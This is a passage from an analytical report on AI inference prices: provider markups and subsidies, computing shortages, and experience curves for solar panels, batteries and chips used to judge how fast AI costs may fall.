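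These computing costs include training and research as well as serving customers, so they can be used to calculate a minimum markup but not the profit on an answer. Customers paid 2.1 times the total computing cost in the second quarter and 1.7 times in the third. Only part of that computing served customers, so the true markup must have been higher. Anthropic's customers as a group were therefore not getting subsidized computing in 2026. Anthropic may still have lost money on particular products, such as flat-rate subscriptions for heavy users, and the 2025 figures are too weak to show whether customers as a group were subsidized that year.

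OpenAI's accounts are harder to interpret. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports of an audited statement for 2025, with revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. A loss of nearly $21 billion doesn't prove that OpenAI sold inference below cost, because the costs also include research, staff and serving people who use ChatGPT for free.

Some of OpenAI's markups appear to have been high. In early 2025, DeepSeek charged 55 cents per million input tokens for its R1 reasoning model, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. That gap makes a high markup on o1 plausible, but R1 may also have been much cheaper to run, so one competitor's price can't establish Du's conclusion that the premium for reasoning models came from market power rather than cost. OpenAI then cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July 2026. The cost of running an unchanged model seldom drops fivefold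 at once, so the cut also suggests a large markup beforehand, unless OpenAI was willing to lose money afterward.

Developers have good reason to charge a high markup early. On the OpenRouter marketplace, Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of revenue halves within 12 weeks of its initial ramp-up and falls by 96% in its first year, mostly because newer models from rivals replace it. A developer therefore has little time to recover the cost of training. This fits Roodman and Bye's finding that prices fall fastest for newly reached levels of performance.

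Prices and costs can move in opposite directions. Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. In the same quarter, it spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity, which was more expensive than its usual supply and made up about half of its computing bill. Anyone looking only at posted prices would have wrongly concluded that computing was getting cheaper for Anthropic.

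Short-term computing capacity explains only part of Anthropic's change from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a $567 million loss in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, blames that capacity, but Anthropic also recorded about $2 billion in charges for matching donations and would have made a profit without them. The adjusted operating margin, which excludes those charges, shows the effect of expensive computing more clearly. It fell from 19% to 15%.

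### Subsidies and shortages in a forecast

A discount makes the crossover look closer than it is. If the price later rises by a factor of k, the crossover comes ln(k)/ln(g) years later. For example, if a provider charges half of what a task costs it and then doubles the price to break even, the delay is about five months with g = 4.6 and 16 months with g = 1.7, the slow case from Zhu's index.

A crossover can also reverse. If AI costs 70% as much as a person at the discounted price, it costs 140% as much when that price doubles. The firm would then have to wait two or three months at g = 4.6 for AI to become cheaper again, or find another provider.

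Such price increases happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Flash in August 2026. Zhang and colleagues found that when the price of an important model changes on OpenRouter, it rises about as often as it falls. Staying with an old model protects a firm only temporarily, because developers typically stop serving a model about 16 months after its release.

A growing subsidy also makes the price fall faster than the cost. Suppose the cost of serving a task falls threefold in a year, while the provider goes from charging the full cost to charging half of it. The price then falls sixfold. A forecaster who extrapolates that sixfold fall assumes the provider will halve the price relative to cost every year, which no company could afford for long.

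A shortage of computing has the opposite effect. Suppose that for one year computing becomes 50% more expensive instead of 1.3 times cheaper, while algorithms still improve by a factor of 3.5. The overall factor for that year drops from 4.6 to 2.3. If computing then resumes its usual decline from the higher level, a crossover that was more than a year away is delayed by about five months. If prices instead return to their old trend when the shortage ends, tasks that would cross over after that are not delayed.

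Anthropic's computing commitments could leave it with too little capacity or too much. According to Sacra, the company had agreed to about $895 billion of computing purchases and leases by November, about half of it due before 2031. Anthropic warns that some suppliers depend on outside financing, and that tighter credit could delay capacity, reduce it or make it more expensive, as 吕 (2026) reports in *Anthropic更新招股书*. But Anthropic couldn't cancel 70% of the $630 billion in major contracts that Tully counted in the October filing, so if demand is lower than expected, it will have to pay for capacity it doesn't need, and may cut prices to fill it.

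### Which parts could run out

Thinner margins can lower the price only until it reaches cost. If half of Anthropic's computing in the second quarter of 2026 went to serving customers, its accounts would imply an average price about four times the cost of that computing. The one-half share is invented for illustration. A fourfold price cut would leave nothing to pay for staff or for training new models, so the largest practical cut is smaller. Even a full fourfold cut would bring a crossover forward by only 11 months if the price were otherwise falling by a factor of 4.6 a year, and it could happen only once.

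Savings from shorter reasoning end when only the answer is left. In the sample record from OpenAI's developer guide, removing all the reasoning would cut the output to about a seventh, and any further reduction would require a shorter answer. The limit is less clear for agents, since most of their tokens are input they reread at every step.

The most important unknown is how far models can shrink, because smaller models probably account for much of the gain from algorithms. Epoch AI suggests that general-purpose work requires some minimum model size. Similarly, no conventional open model in Gundlach and colleagues' sample scored much above 60% on GPQA Diamond, and they suspect that the experts in a mixture-of-experts model also stop being useful below a certain size. Neither observation establishes the minimum size, because distillation keeps improving and the conventional models in the sample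 were often older.

In Du's figures, an index of models' value for money rose fourfold during 2024 but only 3.5% over the following year, which could be an early sign of a slowdown. However, the index uses prices per token, so it leaves out savings from shorter reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues also still found rapid price declines in a period that ran to November 2025.

Hardware is the slowest source of falling costs. At a factor of 1.3 a year, it takes almost nine years to cut costs tenfold, although the record of chips getting cheaper is much longer than the record for language models.

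Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, expects the cost to providers of running a model with 1 trillion parameters to fall by over 90% from 2025 to 2030, or by a factor of about 1.6 each year. This suggests how fast costs might fall if models stopped shrinking. Gartner expects the savings to come from better chips, fuller use of them, hardware designed for inference and improvements in model design.

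Gartner's forecast holds model size constant, so it leaves out the saving from getting the same result with a smaller model. A 4.6-fold annual fall at fixed performance would compound to about 2,000-fold over the same five years, compared with Gartner's tenfold. The forecast is also for providers' costs, and Gartner doesn't expect providers to pass on all of the savings. Gartner estimates that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot, so a firm that switches from a chatbot to an agent could lose the whole tenfold saving.

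A limit on how small models can get matters most for tasks on which AI is still hundreds of times too expensive. Suppose the price falls by a factor of 4.6 a year for three years, then by only 1.6 a year because models can't shrink any further. A tenfold gap between AI's price and the cost of human labor closes in 18 months, before the slowdown. A thousandfold gap takes eight years to close, instead of about four and a half at the original rate.

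## What experience curves show for solar panels, batteries and chips

Companies have sold language models by the token for only a few years, so there is little price history to extrapolate from. Solar panels, batteries and chips have been getting cheaper for much longer, and their records show how steadily prices can fall, how often the declines stop and how wrong forecasts tend to be. All three have become cheaper far more slowly than AI at a fixed level of performance, by most estimates.

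### Wright's aircraft

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published a study of how the cost of an airplane depends on the number its factory has already built. Each time cumulative production doubles, the cost of a unit falls by about the same percentage. Economists call this regularity Wright's law or the experience curve, and they write it as

cost = a × Q⁻ᵇ

where Q is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit and b determines how steeply the cost falls. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ, so the percentage saved per doubling is

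learning rate = 1 − 2⁻ᵇ

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates that b is 0.38 for solar panels. Since 2 to the power −0.38 is 0.77, the learning rate is 23%. If a panel costs $100 when the industry has made 1,000 of them, it will cost $77 when the industry has made 2,000 and $59 when it has made 4,000. Each further 23% cut takes twice as many new panels as the last. A tenfold fall in cost takes almost nine doublings, which multiply the total number of panels made by over 400.

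According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, Wright's own hypothesis was about the average labor cost of all the planes so far, not the cost of the latest one. If the first plane takes 100 hours and the average falls by 20% when production doubles, the first two planes average 80 hours, so the second takes only 60. After a long production run, the average and the latest plane's cost fall by the same percentage with each doubling.

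Wright also considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out. Records for solar panels, batteries and chips include gains from new designs too. The closest AI equivalent of Wright's case is an unchanged model that its provider learns to run more cheaply. The posted prices of unchanged models fall only slowly, so an experience curve for AI has to include new models to capture most of the price decline.

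Lafond and colleagues estimated learning rates for 51 technologies, ranging from 5% for wind turbines to more than 80% for milk and cars. Early studies made 20% seem normal, which they think was almost surely the result of a biased sample. Despite milk's high learning rate, its cost falls by only 2% a year, because its cumulative production takes about a century to double. A learning rate is therefore of little use for predicting a date unless we also know how fast production is growing.

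### Output and time give nearly the same forecast

The main alternative to Wright's law is a generalized version of Moore's law. Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In the generalized version, the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year, however much of it people make:

cost = c × e⁻ᵐᵗ

Here c is the starting cost, t is the number of years and m is the annual decline in the natural log of cost. A crossover forecast that divides cost by a constant factor g each year assumes a Moore-type trend, with g = eᵐ.

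The two laws differ a great deal in what they imply for policy. If Wright's law is causal, a government can make solar panels cheaper by buying more of them. If Moore's law is right, it just has to wait. But in 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that they make the same prediction when cumulative production grows exponentially. If production grows at a rate r, then Q = Q₀eʳᵗ, where Q₀ is cumulative production at the start. Substituting this into Wright's formula gives

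cost = aQ₀⁻ᵇ × e⁻ᵇʳᵗ

If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate r, and cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −b, then cost falls exponentially at rate m = br, which is Moore's law. For solar panels, b is 0.380 and r is 0.318, so m should be 0.121. The measured value is also 0.121, which means cost falls 11% a year.

Cumulative production often grows exponentially, partly because a running total smooths out yearly changes in output. A factory that has made a million units still adds to that total in a bad year. So for most products, we can't tell from past data which law is right. The laws give different forecasts only if production starts to grow faster or slower than before.

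### Solar panels

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost 82 cents, about 2,330 times less. Since 1980, the price had fallen by an average of about 10% a year.

This decline stalled in the 2000s, when manufacturers ran short of polysilicon, the purified silicon in most solar panels. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used solar data ending in 2009 and noted that costs had recently risen because of materials and other effects. Industry experts expected the rise to be a short-lived aberration. They were right, but someone who fitted a trend to only those years would have concluded that solar power had stopped getting cheaper.

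The price of solar electricity also depends on the rest of the installation, which Farmer and Lafond point out has not become cheaper as fast as the panels.

### Batteries

Colin McKerracher of BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, reports that the average price of lithium-ion battery packs fell by about 16% a year, from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour of capacity in 2010 to $108 in 2025.

The price of lithium-ion battery packs rose 5% after inflation in 2026, to $117 per kilowatt-hour, according to Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*. The comparable 2025 price was $111, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). Without adjusting for inflation, the rise was 8%. The only other annual rise since 2010 was in 2022. The price then fell to $139 in 2023 and $115 in 2024, according to Energy-Storage.news'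 *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025).

*全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (陆, 2026) attributes the 2026 rise to higher-than-expected demand for grid storage batteries, shortages of some types of cell and more expensive raw materials. These causes had little to do with battery technology. Pack prices rose by 23% for stationary storage but only 2% for electric vehicles. Prices also varied by region, rising by 16% in North America, where there were new tariffs and more local production, and falling by 4% in Europe, where buyers had better access to cheap Chinese batteries.

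Some of the earlier falls in battery prices also had little to do with technology. In 2025, the price dropped 8% even though metals were getting more expensive, partly because manufacturers had built too much capacity and were competing hard for customers. Thinner margins and shortages can change the price of a battery even when the cost of making it stays the same, and they can do the same to the price of AI.

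Short-term forecasts of battery prices are also unreliable. In December 2025, BloombergNEF expected the price to fall by 3% to $105 per kilowatt-hour in 2026, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025). The actual price was about $114 in the same year's dollars, so the forecast was 8% too low.

Evelina Stoikou, who heads BloombergNEF's battery supply chain research, told Kothari that such disruptions typically aren't enough to change the trajectory over five or ten years. The record so far supports her, since even after two annual rises, packs cost 92% less than in 2010, adjusted for inflation, an average fall of about 15% a year. BloombergNEF expects prices to start falling again in 2027, but more gradually than in the past.

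We can't calculate a learning rate from these prices alone. It would be 15%, the same as the annual fall in price, if cumulative battery production had doubled every year, and 27% if it had doubled every two years.

### Chips

Chips have the fastest long-running price declines. In the data that Lafond and colleagues used, transistor prices fell 39% a year over 38 years, and the price of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, fell 36% a year over 37 years.

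Even these declines were not steady. If annual price changes follow a normal distribution with the average and spread that Lafond and colleagues measured for each technology, the price rises in about one year in eight for DRAM and about one year in five for solar panels.

Chips now seem to be getting cheaper more slowly. The cost of a given amount of computing on AI hardware falls by about 23% a year, while the price of a transistor historically fell by 39% a year. The comparison is rough because these are different measures, but forecasters still shouldn't apply the 39% rate to the hardware part of AI's costs.

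The next table compares the records. The learning rates and annual falls come from estimates by Lafond and colleagues, except for batteries, where the learning rates are the two illustrative rates above.

| Technology | Years of data | Learning rate | Annual fall | Annual reduction factor | Time to fall tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wind turbines | 19 | 5% | 4% | 1.04 | 61 years |
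| Solar panels | 41 | 23% | 11% | 1.13 | 19 years |
| Battery packs | 17 | 15% to 27% | 15% | 1.17 | 15 years |
| DRAM | 37 | 38% | 36% | 1.6 | 5 years |
| Transistors | 38 | 44% | 39% | 1.6 | 5 years |
| Hard disks | 19 | 47% | 45% | 1.8 | 4 years |

In Farmer and Lafond's data, DNA sequencing improved faster than any of these. Its cost fell by a factor of 2.3 a year, although their data on it cover only 13 years. The central assumption suggested earlier for AI computing, a factor of 4.6 a year, is about twice that, and Roodman and Bye's average is a factor of 13.

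But Roodman and Bye's figure is for the cheapest models, while the solar and battery series are average selling prices. Indices of the whole AI market are a fairer comparison. The index by Zhang and colleagues, with a factor of 3.4 a year, would still be faster than anything in Farmer and Lafond's data. Zhu's factor of 1.7 is almost the same as that for transistors.

That comparison isn't exact either, because both AI indices adjust for quality and most of the historical series don't. A modern television is much better than an old one, so the fall in television prices understates how much cheaper a television of fixed quality has become. Even so, Zhu's rate isn't pessimistic by historical standards. If AI computing got cheaper at that rate for 30 years, it would match one of the best records of any technology.

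### Technologies that didn't get cheaper

Some technologies, unlike solar panels and chips, don't get cheaper as people make more of them. Nuclear power is the obvious example. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, at about the time solar cells found their first practical use. In Farmer and Lafond's US data, the cost of nuclear electricity then rose by a factor of two or three. The industry was gaining experience, but part of what it learned was that plants needed to be safer, and making them safer raised costs.

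Experts didn't see this coming. For several decades, their forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

After inflation, the price of coal has moved within a factor of about three over 150 years without any long-term trend, and it is now roughly what it was in 1890. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of electricity from a coal plant, so even a free plant would cut that cost by only 60%, unless it also burned less coal. The cost of human checking similarly limits how cheap AI work can become.

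Researchers often leave such cases out. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that hadn't improved by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, corn and cane sugar. This suited their purpose of studying improving technologies, but they judged improvement from each technology's whole record, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. Their results therefore understate the risk for someone who doesn't yet know whether a cost decline will last.

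Lafond and colleagues warn of a similar problem with their own data. Most of the data come from experience curves that other researchers had already published, and people are more likely to plot a curve for a product that is getting cheaper.

### Testing the laws on past data

A good fit to past prices doesn't show that a law can predict future ones. Nagy and colleagues tested this by hindcasting, which means pretending to be in some past year, fitting a formula to the data up to then and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. They did this for 62 technologies and six formulas:

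- Moore's law, in which cost depends on time.
- Wright's law, in which cost depends on cumulative production.
- Wright's law with a delay of one year.
- Goddard's law, in which cost depends on annual production, as it would if all savings came from economies of scale.
- A combination of Wright's and Goddard's laws.
- A combination of Wright's and Moore's laws.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law did nearly as well. Goddard's law did worse over short horizons, which suggests that producers learn from experience as well as benefit from larger factories.

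The combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison. Sahal's result helps explain why. When production rises steadily over time, a regression can't separate the effects of production and time on cost. A few random fluctuations may lead it to attribute nearly all of the fall to one of them, and the forecast then goes wrong when those fluctuations don't repeat. A more realistic formula can therefore predict worse, especially with only ten or twenty years of data.

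Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the remaining laws. Beer, sodium and aluminum were among the easiest to predict.

Lafond and colleagues compared Wright's and Moore's laws again, using a different statistical method and 51 technologies. When one law gave a forecast that was much too high, the other usually did too. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, even though its forecasts used the amounts that producers went on to make, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Lafond and colleagues conclude that Moore's law is simpler and almost as accurate for ordinary forecasts that assume production will keep growing as before.

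### How wrong a forecast is likely to be

Farmer and Lafond worked out how fast the errors of a Moore-type forecast grow. They treat the log of the price as a random walk with drift, so each year's log price is last year's plus the average annual change and a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so after a shortage the price starts falling again from its new level instead of returning to its old trend line.

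To forecast h years ahead, they take the average change over the past m years and assume that it continues. If the annual changes have a standard deviation of K, the variance of the forecast error is approximately

K² × (h + h²/m)

The first term, h, comes from the shocks that add up between now and the forecast date, and would remain even if we knew the true trend. The second term, h²/m, comes from estimating the trend from limited data. If the estimated trend is wrong by 2 percentage points a year, the forecast is off by about 20 points after ten years and 40 after twenty. This error grows in proportion to the horizon, so its variance grows with the square of the horizon. A longer record reduces this error.

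The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the past data. In longer forecasts, uncertainty about the trend is the larger term. Data on AI prices cover only a few years, so this applies to any AI price forecast that extends further than that.

Farmer and Lafond estimate that K is 0.15 for solar panels. The table shows the typical error (one standard deviation) that the formula gives for a technology with the same K.

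| Years ahead | Typical error with 6 years of past prices | Typical error with 34 years of past prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | factor of 1.2 | factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | factor of 1.6 | factor of 1.4 |
| 10 | factor of 2.3 | factor of 1.7 |
| 20 | factor of 4.5 | factor of 2.3 |

If the forecast is $1 and the typical error is a factor of 2.3, the price has about a two-thirds chance of being between 43 cents and $2.30.

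Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past prices for 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts, each using only six years of prices to predict up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but their variance was about twice as large as predicted, apparently because shocks tend to come in runs, with one unusually bad year often following another. Allowing for this raises the typical error of the ten-year solar forecast based on 34 years of data from a factor of 1.7 to about 2.1.

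They also found that forecasts improved when they used more years of past prices. If trends had often changed direction, old prices would have been misleading and a shorter record would have worked better. Over long horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though the difference was not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead.

They also found that technologies that improve faster tend to have larger shocks, which makes AI prices harder to forecast. In a straight-line fit, K, the typical size of the shocks, is about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the annual fall in log price. AI prices are falling too fast for this line to give a trustworthy number, but we should expect their shocks to be much larger than those for solar panels.

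Farmer and Lafond also used their method to calculate the chance that one technology becomes cheaper than another, which is a crossover forecast. They compared solar panels with a hypothetical competitor that cost a third as much in 2013 and whose price had no trend. With the log of solar's price falling by 0.10 a year, the simple crossover formula gives an expected crossover after ln(3)/0.10, or about 11, years. In their model, the chance that solar is cheaper by then is exactly 50%. Making the competitor's price more volatile leaves that date unchanged but makes an early or late crossover more likely.

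A trend with realistic error bars may still be better than a more elaborate model. Energy forecasters have made large mistakes in both directions, expecting too little of solar power and too much of nuclear power. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that most models of the energy economy had underestimated how fast renewable energy would spread and overestimated its cost. They instead used probabilistic cost forecasts, a method they say has been tested on more than 50 technologies.

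### How much of the fall comes from production?

Even a perfect experience curve wouldn't prove that making more of a product makes it cheaper. Falling prices could instead increase production, since people buy more of a product when it costs less. Or both could depend on something else, such as discoveries in another industry. Researchers can't use ordinary production data to tell which explanation is right, because cumulative production and time increase together.

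*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses US military production in the Second World War as a natural experiment. Demand depended mainly on the needs of the battlefield, not on price, and output rose sharply and then fell instead of following a smooth exponential curve. The study's data cover the labor needed to make ships, aircraft and vehicles (152 monthly series), the overall fall in cost for more than 500 military products, and indices of contract prices.

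One of the vehicles was an armored car that Ford began making in May 1943. Production peaked at 400 cars a month that September and had dropped sharply by the next spring, but the labor needed per car kept falling. This is evidence against economies of scale as the main cause, because they would have shrunk along with production. Learning from experience and general progress over time could each explain the falling labor, so data from one vehicle isn't enough to tell them apart.

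Across all the data, Lafond and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in costs to experience and half to progress that would have happened anyway. The split varied a lot between products, and for some, extra production made little difference to costs.

"Experience" covers more than workers getting better at their jobs. Early researchers attributed most of the savings in building Liberty ships, the cargo ships that US yards mass-produced during World War II, to learning. Peter Thompson later collected better data on the yards' equipment and found that investment in equipment explained most of the savings. Research spending can have a similar effect, since a company that expects to sell more of a product has more reason to pay for improving it. The research explanation seems closer to AI, where better algorithms account for much of the fall in price.

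The split matters if production stops growing at its old rate. The next table applies it to solar panels, whose cumulative production doubled about every 2.2 years in the historical data. The table is only an illustration, since the share for solar panels may differ from the share for wartime weapons.

| Cumulative production | Annual fall if only time matters | Annual fall if only production matters | Annual fall if each accounts for half |
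| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stops growing | 11% | 0% | 6% |
| Doubles every 2.2 years, as before | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Doubles every 1.1 years | 11% | 21% | 17% |

If production keeps growing as before, the forecaster doesn't need to know whether time or production makes costs fall. If production stops growing, a tenfold fall in cost takes 19 years if time is the only cause, and 38 years if time and production contribute equally. If production is the only cause, costs never fall that far.

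## Fitting an experience curve to AI inference

To fit an experience curve to AI, a forecaster needs to know how fast the price falls and how fast cumulative output grows. Estimates of the price decline vary widely, and there is no agreed unit for output. Comparing prices over calendar time requires only price data, so it is a good starting point.

### AI and other technologies by calendar time

The price of AI is falling 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye. That is four times faster than the price of DNA sequencing, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity in the century up to 1973. These multiples appear to be ratios of logarithmic rates, so "18 times faster" would mean that AI's price falls by the same factor in one year as the price of batteries did in 18.

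We can check this with the battery record. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that batteries in Epoch AI's data became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024, which is a logarithmic decline of ln(100)/33, or 0.14 a year. A 13-fold annual decline is ln(13), or 2.56 a year, which is 18 times as fast. If Epoch AI had compared annual percentages instead, the same ratio would mean that battery prices fell by about 5% a year (92%/18), making batteries only about six times cheaper after 33 years.

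Dividing ln(13) by each multiple gives these annual rates:

| Technology | How many times faster AI's price falls | Annual fall in price | Time to fall tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI at a fixed score | – | 92% | 11 months |
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 47% | 3.6 years |
| Computing | 6 | 35% | 5.4 years |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 13% | 16 years |
| Electricity | 54 | 5% | 48 years |

The comparison covers a few early years of AI but decades of the other technologies, including their slow periods. TechSpot notes that the AI data begin in 2023, with rougher estimates for earlier years, and that the computing data end in 2001.

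The multiples also depend on the price index. With Zhang and colleagues' use-weighted index, which falls by a factor of 3.4 a year, AI gets cheaper about nine times as fast as batteries, three times as fast as computing and twice as fast as DNA sequencing. With the 40% annual fall that Zhu found, AI still gets cheaper more than three times as fast as batteries, but only slightly faster than computing and more slowly than DNA sequencing.

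### What to count as output

Tokens are the most obvious unit of output. According to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), the company processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, about 480 trillion in May 2025 and more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. Monthly volume grew about 49-fold in the first year and 7-fold in the second.

An experience curve uses the running total of tokens processed, which we have to estimate. If volume grew at a steady exponential rate between those dates, Google had processed about 1.5 quadrillion tokens by May 2025 and 18.7 quadrillion by May 2026, a 12.7-fold rise. The total grew faster than monthly volume because in May 2025 it equaled only about three months' use at that month's rate.

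Outside developers reach Google's models through an API, which handled about 19 billion tokens a minute in May 2026. That is roughly a quarter of Google's monthly total, so most of the tokens probably came from Google's own products, where nobody pays by the token. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that API traffic has since reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, a rise of 40% in three months. At that pace, it would grow 3.8-fold in a year.

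Some markets are growing faster. *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?*, an article from the venture capital firm Wing VC, reports that paid traffic on OpenRouter grew from 5 to 25 trillion tokens a week in six months. But OpenRouter's volume is only about 3% of Google's, and some of the growth may come from customers who used to buy directly from developers.

Computing power has grown more slowly than tokens. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The running total grows at nearly the same rate. These chips also train models and run experiments, so their sales measure the industry's computing capacity rather than how much inference it runs.

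Spending is growing at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But spending is a poor measure of output when prices are falling, because a dollar buys more each year.

### Implied learning rates

Suppose the price falls by a factor of g in a year while cumulative output grows by a factor of G. The learning rate is then

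learning rate = 1 − 2^(−ln(g)/ln(G))

If cumulative output grows tenfold a year, for example, it doubles 3.3 times. If the price falls 13-fold over those 3.3 doublings, it falls 54% per doubling. The next table gives the decline per doubling for three of the published price declines and each measure of output, assuming that each growth rate is steady enough to apply to cumulative output.

| Measure of cumulative output | Growth in a year | If the price falls 13-fold | If it falls 5-fold | If it falls 40% |
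| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round number for illustration | 10-fold | 54% | 38% | 14% |
| Google's tokens, year to May 2026 | 12.7-fold | 50% | 36% | 13% |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4-fold | 72% | 55% | 23% |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3-fold | 80% | 64% | 28% |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | 86% | 70% | 32% |

Solar panels have a learning rate of about 23%. With Zhu's 40% annual fall in price, AI's learning rate could be somewhat lower or somewhat higher than that. With a threshold estimate of a 5- or 13-fold fall, it is well above solar's on every measure of output. Whether AI looks exceptional therefore depends largely on the choice of price index.

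The measure of output matters almost as much. For a 13-fold fall in price, the learning rate is 50% if we count Google's tokens and 86% if we count chips. The 86% rate would mean that each doubling of computing power by itself makes AI seven times cheaper, which is hard to believe. Chip sales probably leave out most of what is improving, since the same chips now produce far more useful answers.

The table's AI units also don't match. For solar panels, price is in dollars per watt and output is in watts. For AI, price is per answer of fixed quality, but output is in tokens, dollars or computing power.

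One way to estimate how much fixed-quality AI customers bought is to divide spending by the price index. Menlo Ventures, as cited by Wing VC, estimates that businesses spent 3.2 times as much on generative AI in 2025 as in 2024. If the price of a given result fell 13-fold, they bought about 42 times as much AI, which implies a learning rate of 38%, the same as for DRAM. The implied rate would be 33% if the price fell fivefold and 19% if it fell 40%.

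By this method, AI looks like other fast-improving technologies. But the range is narrower partly because of how the learning rate is calculated. Overestimating the price fall also overestimates output, so the two errors partly cancel, and the learning rate can't exceed 50% while spending is growing. The calculation also wrongly assumes that prices fell as much for all customers as they did for the cheapest models.

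For AI chips, the units match without adjustment. Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. This is faster than Robi Rahman's estimate of 30% a year. Combined with 2.5-fold annual growth in cumulative computing power sold, it gives a learning rate of 26%, or 21% to 32% across the interval. AI chips therefore seem to have about the same learning rate as solar panels.

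### Is it really learning from output?

A learning rate is useful for forecasting only if the relationship between price and output lasts, and there are several reasons to doubt that it will.

Cumulative tokens are an imperfect measure of experience because they can grow faster or slower than useful work. A model that reasons more briefly uses fewer tokens to reach the same result, while an agent that rereads its history uses many more without producing more.

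Solar panels have changed over time, but their capacity is still measured in watts. The closest equivalent for AI would be a count of completed tasks of a fixed kind, such as invoices reconciled to a stated standard. A company that keeps such records could fit a curve to them, although its output would be only a small part of the industry's.

A more serious difficulty is that much of the improvement comes from research and training. Unlike Wright's factory workers, who got better by building airplanes, a trained model doesn't usually improve just by answering more questions. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) compares planning a large language model's training to using Wright's curve, "with tokens in place of aircraft". Those tokens are training data, so the comparison is about how good the model becomes and gives no reason to expect that serving more customers makes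 an answer cheaper.

Research output may depend on quantities other than the amount of AI sold to customers. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits five decades of AI research output with a formula whose two inputs are research labor and computing. In that formula, doubling labor raises research output by 74%, and doubling computing raises it by 15%. The formula also includes a term for research productivity that grows exponentially with time, which is closer to Moore's law than to Wright's.

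Solar panels owe much of their progress to laboratory research and to techniques and purified silicon from chipmakers, so factory practice alone doesn't explain why they became over 2,000 times cheaper. Production can still matter indirectly by encouraging innovation, as Our World in Data argues for batteries. A technique that saves 10% of the computing is worth far more to an AI company that serves quadrillions of tokens than to one that serves few, and revenue from those tokens also pays for research.

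This reply works as long as research and sales grow together. Investors have paid for much of AI research in the hope of future sales. According to Epoch AI, companies use many times as much computing on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on final training runs. If investors cut that funding, progress could slow even while customers used more tokens, and a curve fitted to tokens would not predict the slowdown.

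A third problem is that a few years of data can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. The two are easiest to tell apart when output growth changes sharply, as it did for chip sales after 2023. The slowdown from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth cut the growth rate roughly in half on a log scale. If experience measured in computing power were the only cause of falling prices, a price that fell 13-fold a year before the slowdown would have fallen less than fourfold a year afterward.

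Roodman and Bye instead give an average of 13-fold since 2023 and cite coarser evidence that the rate was about the same as far back as November 2021. That favors a calendar trend, but Zhu's index stopped falling in the first half of 2026, which fits a slowdown.

Neither finding is strong evidence, because prices move so irregularly. For example, the cost of reaching a given score on FrontierMath hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

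An experience curve fitted to a short record can be misleading. Computing power per dollar for AI chips was nearly flat until mid-2024, even though sales had grown sixfold in 2023. It then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, when sales were growing more slowly. This is probably because new chip generations arrive every couple of years regardless of sales, but a curve fitted to those few years would imply that faster production delays progress.

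Knowledge also spreads quickly between AI companies. Du reports that OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34% in three years, while DeepSeek, with much lower prices, went from nothing to 13% in 18 months. If each company learned only from its own output, OpenAI's early lead in sales should have given it a lasting cost advantage. Epoch AI (2026) likewise describes Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1 closing in on US frontier models released only months earlier.

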